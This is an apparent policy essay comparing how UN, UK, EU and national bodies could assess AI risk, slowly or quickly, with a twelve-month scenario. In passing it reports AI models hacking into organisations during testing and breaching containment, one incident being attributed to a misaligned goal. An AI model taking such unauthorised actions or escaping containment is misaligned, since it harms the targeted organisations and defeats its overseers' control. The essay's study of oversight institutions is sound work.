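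The UN's AI panel could collect data from governments regularly, as UNSCEAR does. Many governments will soon hold useful records, such as the incident reports that California's SB 53 requires, and most have employment statistics that could show which workers AI affects. Answering a yearly request with a fixed deadline would take them little effort.

UNSCEAR's narrow task is also worth copying. It reports the effects of radiation and leaves safety standards to others. AI assessors could report how often attackers get past a safeguard and let regulators decide what failure rate is acceptable.

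### National reports in a common form

Fournier-Tombs describes how several UN bodies collect evidence that no central panel could gather alone. The World Health Organization does this for epidemic risks, the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear risks, and the International Civil Aviation Organization for aviation. The UN body writes a common framework, and national bodies assess the risks in their own countries and report back. The UN body combines the reports and asks for any missing information.

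National bodies know their own laws, languages and industries, and reporting can build expertise in countries that have little of it. But some reports arrive late or incomplete, and countries may apply the same framework differently.

Compulsory national reporting usually rests on an international agreement, and AI has no such agreement. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, would probably not take part, so national reports would reveal little about unreleased models. They could still show how countries use AI and what harm it does there, including in places where few researchers work. Countries without an AI institute could leave the first round of reporting to an outside observatory, such as the OECD's or UNESCO's.

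Food security experts place vulnerable areas on a five-level scale of food insecurity, and crossing a set level can trigger intervention. A similar scale for AI would appeal to governments that want a clear signal, but it would need a measure that keeps the same meaning from year to year, which rules out test scores. Confirmed incidents of serious harm would be a better starting point because officials could compare them across years even after the models had changed.

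## Combining slow and fast reviews

No single assessment of AI is likely to be quick, technically deep and acceptable to most governments, so several researchers have proposed dividing the work. The best-known plan came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. In the resulting paper, Pouget and 23 colleagues recommended two separate reports with limited coordination between them.

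### The two-report proposal

The UN would produce the slow report. Scientists and government officials would write it together over several years, much as they do at the IPCC, and it would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. Pouget and colleagues accepted that this would make the report slower and less scientifically independent. They thought the negotiation itself was valuable, because the people involved would also deal with one another in other international forums and in their own countries' policymaking. They also doubted that anyone could fully copy the IPCC, since similar bodies have gained less influence and governments have become more prone to gridlock.

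Independent academics would write the fast report at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would otherwise have little say. The writers would therefore be free to include forecasts and scenarios, which governments could easily politicize because the evidence can't yet settle them. The report would build on the UK-led safety report but have a permanent home, long-term funding and a lasting mandate.

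The two bodies could support each other in modest ways. The UN could sign a memorandum formally requesting the annual report as an input to its own work, and the two could exchange observers or share advisers and staff. Pouget and colleagues warned against going much further. If the scientists had to wait for a UN decision before publishing, a dispute among governments would also delay their report, and they might come under pressure to make their findings match the UN's. The UN shouldn't rely on the annual report alone, because countries that had no part in writing it might then reject both the report and the UN's work.

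The case for two bodies depends on the claim that one organisation can't keep a political process from slowing or softening a scientific one. Pouget and colleagues held this view less firmly than their main recommendation suggests. They conceded that the UN could conceivably run the annual report on the UNSCEAR model, and that if the world could have only one process, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

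### Choosing a host for the annual report

Pouget and colleagues judged possible hosts by four criteria. Competence covers money, contacts, expertise and experience. Independence means drawing on many governments and companies without letting any of them capture the work. Robustness is the ability to continue without distortion when the host's members or funders quarrel. Global inclusiveness requires support from a wide range of countries including, at a minimum, those most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI.

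| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes had skilled staff and close contact with developers, but most were new, and only ten countries and the EU had committed to having one. The OECD already publishes expert reports every year, such as its *Economic Outlook*. But its 38 members decide by consensus, and China isn't one of them. The International Science Council is a nongovernmental federation of scientific organisations, including the US National Academies. It usually raises money project by project, and developers might take it less seriously than a body backed by governments.

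Pouget and colleagues offered these ratings only as a starting point, and one now looks too high. They rated the institutes' network strong on robustness because a small, technical group seemed unlikely to have dramatic disagreements. But the Trump administration asked US developers to keep new models from the British institute, which suggests that such disagreements are more likely than they seemed, even though the request has since been withdrawn. The OECD also looks riskier than it did in 2024, because the United States is a member and could block a consensus.

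To be minimally inclusive, a host needs both the United States and China. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Getting both is hard for any host because the United States rejects global governance of AI. The International Science Council may now be the best candidate, because American scientists can take part through their own academies whatever the White House thinks. Its weakness is funding, which a few governments could fix by paying for several years in advance.

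No new host has taken over the UK-led process. Pouget and colleagues had advised keeping it going until a successor was ready, and that is the part of their plan that governments have followed, perhaps mostly by default.

### Two independent reports

The UN's panel reports every year, and governments don't approve its findings. It therefore resembles the safety report much more than Pouget and colleagues intended, and the UN has not taken on the slow, political role. No organization currently writes an assessment of AI jointly with governments.

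At least four of the UN panel's seven working groups (those on AI science, the economy, security, and management) cover subjects that are also in the safety report, though the report's narrower 2026 edition reduced the overlap. More bodies may follow. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, in a plan that 20 other countries have signed and the EU has backed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

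A second report is a more useful check when it repeats fewer of the first report's mistakes. By the formula for averaging experts' estimates, adding a second report removes 35% of the error variance if the two reports' errors have a correlation of 0.3, but only 5% if the correlation is 0.9.

The two reports' findings on AI capabilities are probably highly correlated, because both rely on METR's measurements and on documents from the same few developers, and Yoshua Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other. An official who finds the same doubling time in both reports has found only one estimate. A second opinion should be worth more on jobs or languages, where the UN panel's more varied membership may know of different studies.

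The overlap has two other benefits. A government that distrusts a report run from London may accept one from a panel that the General Assembly appointed. And if Britain stopped paying for the safety report, governments would still have an annual assessment. The main drawback is that both bodies need time from specialists and reviewers, who are in short supply.

Better timing would make the overlap more useful. The last safety report came out in February, and the next UN report is due in May. If both keep to those months every year, with evidence cutoffs two months before publication, a new development would wait just under six months on average, and at most 11, for a report that could cover it. Publishing the reports six months apart would reduce the average to five months and the maximum to eight. With only one annual report, the average would be eight months and the maximum 14. Governments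 have tied both reports to international meetings, so moving either may be difficult, but a short safety update each autumn would fill most of the gap.

The two bodies could also publish a joint list of the questions they disagree on, with a sentence or two explaining each disagreement. This would take a few people a few days, and officials would no longer have to compare hundreds of pages to find out whether the second report changes anything.

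### The Oxford plan for one body

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to get both speeds from a single UN body. Robert Trager had also helped to write the two-report proposal. The plan has three layers:

- **Four working groups** of 15 to 20 experts each would meet every two weeks. They would cover capabilities and risks, effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and the UN's development goals.
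- **An expert committee** of 15 to 20 people without direct ties to government or industry would meet monthly, lead the groups and write the annual report.
- **An advisory council** of 40 governments, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms, would meet three times a year. It would approve the experts and the annual report.

Each working group would report on its subject and update the report six months later. It could also write an urgent report when something important happened. Governments could request urgent reports, but the group's chair would choose the topics, so governments couldn't prevent a report. The groups would publish regular and urgent reports as preliminary drafts as soon as their members agreed, and issue final versions after consulting the expert committee. The committee could start on the annual report while the groups were still updating their findings.

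Because the council would decide by a two-thirds majority, 27 governments could amend a sentence of the annual report, and 14 could withhold approval. About ten governments have been enough to prevent a consensus on the IPCC's timetable, but that many could not block a decision by this council.

Early publication might be the plan's best safeguard, though Morse and colleagues don't present it as a check on governments. The working groups' findings would be public before the council voted, so a journalist could compare them with the council's version and see what governments had changed. The council could still weaken the version that most ministers read.

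The experts would save time by including every credible position instead of settling on one, and readers would also see how uncertain the evidence is. But someone still has to decide which positions are credible, and an official gains little from receiving three positions unless the experts indicate how strong each one is.

The larger difficulty is the workload. The plan needs 75 to 100 experts and at least eight working group papers a year, plus the annual report and any urgent ones. The UN panel, with 40 members, has produced one preliminary report and two briefs since March 2026. Morse and colleagues expected some experts to leave quickly because of the workload, and proposed that institutions with permanent staff provide vice-chairs. They suggested the UK's AI Security Institute for the group on capabilities and risks, partly to make it easier to merge that group's work with the safety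 report. This is much closer cooperation than the two-report proposal allowed. It might lead a US official who distrusts the safety report to distrust the UN's too.

The General Assembly kept the plan's annual report but left out its council of governments. Thematic briefs serve roughly the same purpose as the plan's urgent reports.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act created a scientific panel of experts that advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI. The panel doesn't have to write a regular report. Its most distinctive power is to send the office a "qualified alert" about a model.

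The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. They can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission must publish their declarations of interest, while the UN panel doesn't publish its members' declarations. For each task, the Commission can appoint a lead expert, or rapporteur, and two contributors.

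The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal test for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also apply the systemic-risk label to models with equivalent capabilities.

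An alert needs a simple majority of members, currently 31 of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it, counted from when the office has all the information it wants. It can close the alert, demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or request changes. A rapporteur with the support of a third of the members can also ask the office to demand information that the panel needs for its own work. The office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

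The panel started late. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until the AI Office gained its full powers in August 2026, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But the Commission appointed the members only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was nobody to send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

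National quotas may have contributed to the delay, and critics feared that they would also reduce the panel's expertise. Each country in the European Economic Area (EEA), which includes the EU, should have at least one expert if it has a qualified applicant, and at least four-fifths of the members must come from EEA countries. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply a suitable expert (Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*). The European Commission seems to have used what freedom it had, since eleven members come from outside the EEA, one fewer than the maximum (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Bengio is one of them. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another author of the two-report proposal, as chair.

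The panel's first visible work followed the security incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, as KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, ten weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, and then contributed questions to further requests sent to both companies. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects in the EU, and the changes the companies had made.

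The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes this work but mentions no qualified alert. That doesn't mean the power has failed, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents from the news and an alert would have added little. Alerts should be most useful for dangers that the office hasn't noticed.

The rules make such alerts harder to send. Members can start one on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. If a company shares confidential documents, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see them, so most of the 31 members voting for an alert would have to trust three colleagues. An alert also concerns a model, while the danger may depend on how somebody uses it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has linked the OpenAI incident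 to the combination of a misaligned goal, a capable system and an environment that allowed the agents to act. It sees the problem for governments shifting from models to agents.

Access to models may limit the EU more than its voting rule does, because sixty experts can vote within a day but can't judge a model that nobody in Europe has been able to examine. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders. An official told the newspaper that this could happen again.

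### National combinations

A national government can also pair a regular review with a quick one, often by connecting existing bodies. Britain comes close. Its AI Security Institute houses most of the safety report's secretariat and can also write directly to the prime minister, as it did in November 2026. The annual report is broad and externally reviewed, while a letter can reach ministers within a day. If each letter listed which findings in the latest safety report it changed, ministers could tell which parts of the report to stop relying on.

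California's SB 53 combines quick incident reports with yearly recommendations for updating the law, though neither is an assessment of the evidence. The law doesn't require a successor to the state's working group on frontier AI, but a few of the group's members could meet twice a year, at little cost, to advise the Department of Technology on what the incident reports mean.

Smaller EU countries can use the EU's expert panel instead of setting up their own. A national authority that enforces the AI Act can ask for the panel's help, but only with that enforcement work, so a health ministry that just wanted advice on chatbots would not qualify. The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete request. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

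### One capability over twelve months

Suppose that in month 0 a developer publishes test results showing that its new model can break into a hospital's network and shut it down without human help. A health minister wants to know whether the results are right, how soon other models will be able to do the same, and what hospitals should do.

This comparison of the designs assumes that regular reports stop taking in evidence two months before publication, and that a new result is equally likely to appear at any point in the cycle. An annual report then has no chance of covering the result within one month, a one-in-six chance within four months and a five-in-six chance within 12 months. A report published every six months has a one-in-three chance of covering it within four months and is certain to cover it within eight.

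| Design | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 12 | How well checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-report proposal | Nothing | Probably nothing | Probably a chapter in the annual report; nothing yet from the UN | Thorough outside review if the annual report keeps the safety report's methods |
| Oxford plan | Probably nothing | Probably an urgent report | A regular working group report, and perhaps the annual one | Only the group's own members at first; later the expert committee and governments |
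| UN panel and safety report today | Nothing | Probably a thematic brief | At least one annual report | No named outside reviewers for the brief; outside review for the safety report |
| EU scientific panel | Possibly an alert | Questions to the company, perhaps an evaluation | Possibly orders to the company | A vote of the members, then the AI Office's staff |
| One-off national panel | Nothing | A full report | The same report, now ageing | Outside reviewers, if the panel follows the National Academies |

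Some of these entries are based on real cases. The UN panel published its brief about eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, so a minister would probably have something similar by month 4. The National Academies' climate study took 41 days, but it drew on decades of research, and a panel on a new AI capability would have much less to read. By month 12, that panel's evidence would be about 11 months old. If time horizons kept doubling every four to seven months, the panel's figures for them would be too low by a factor of three to seven.

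The EU panel could in theory act first. If its members voted in the second week, the AI Office would have to respond by about the end of the month. But in 2026, almost four months passed between Anthropic's disclosure and the Commission's account of the panel's questions. Even a fast alert would go to the AI Office, and a health minister in Lisbon might not hear of it in time to protect hospitals.

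In month 1, better procedures would help only a little, because the developer's result may be the only evidence for experts to assess. The minister's best source would be a testing institute that could repeat the experiment. The most useful early advice would be about steps worth taking even if the result is wrong, such as checking that hospitals have working backups.

By month 4, other teams may have repeated the test, and a quick report can compare their results. By month 12, there may also be real attacks to study, and a large assessment can compare the danger with other dangers that the same budget could address. Each later report should state which earlier findings it confirms and which it withdraws. The UN panel could do this in May 2027 for its brief on the OpenAI incident, since officials who acted on the brief in September will need to know whether its conclusions still hold.
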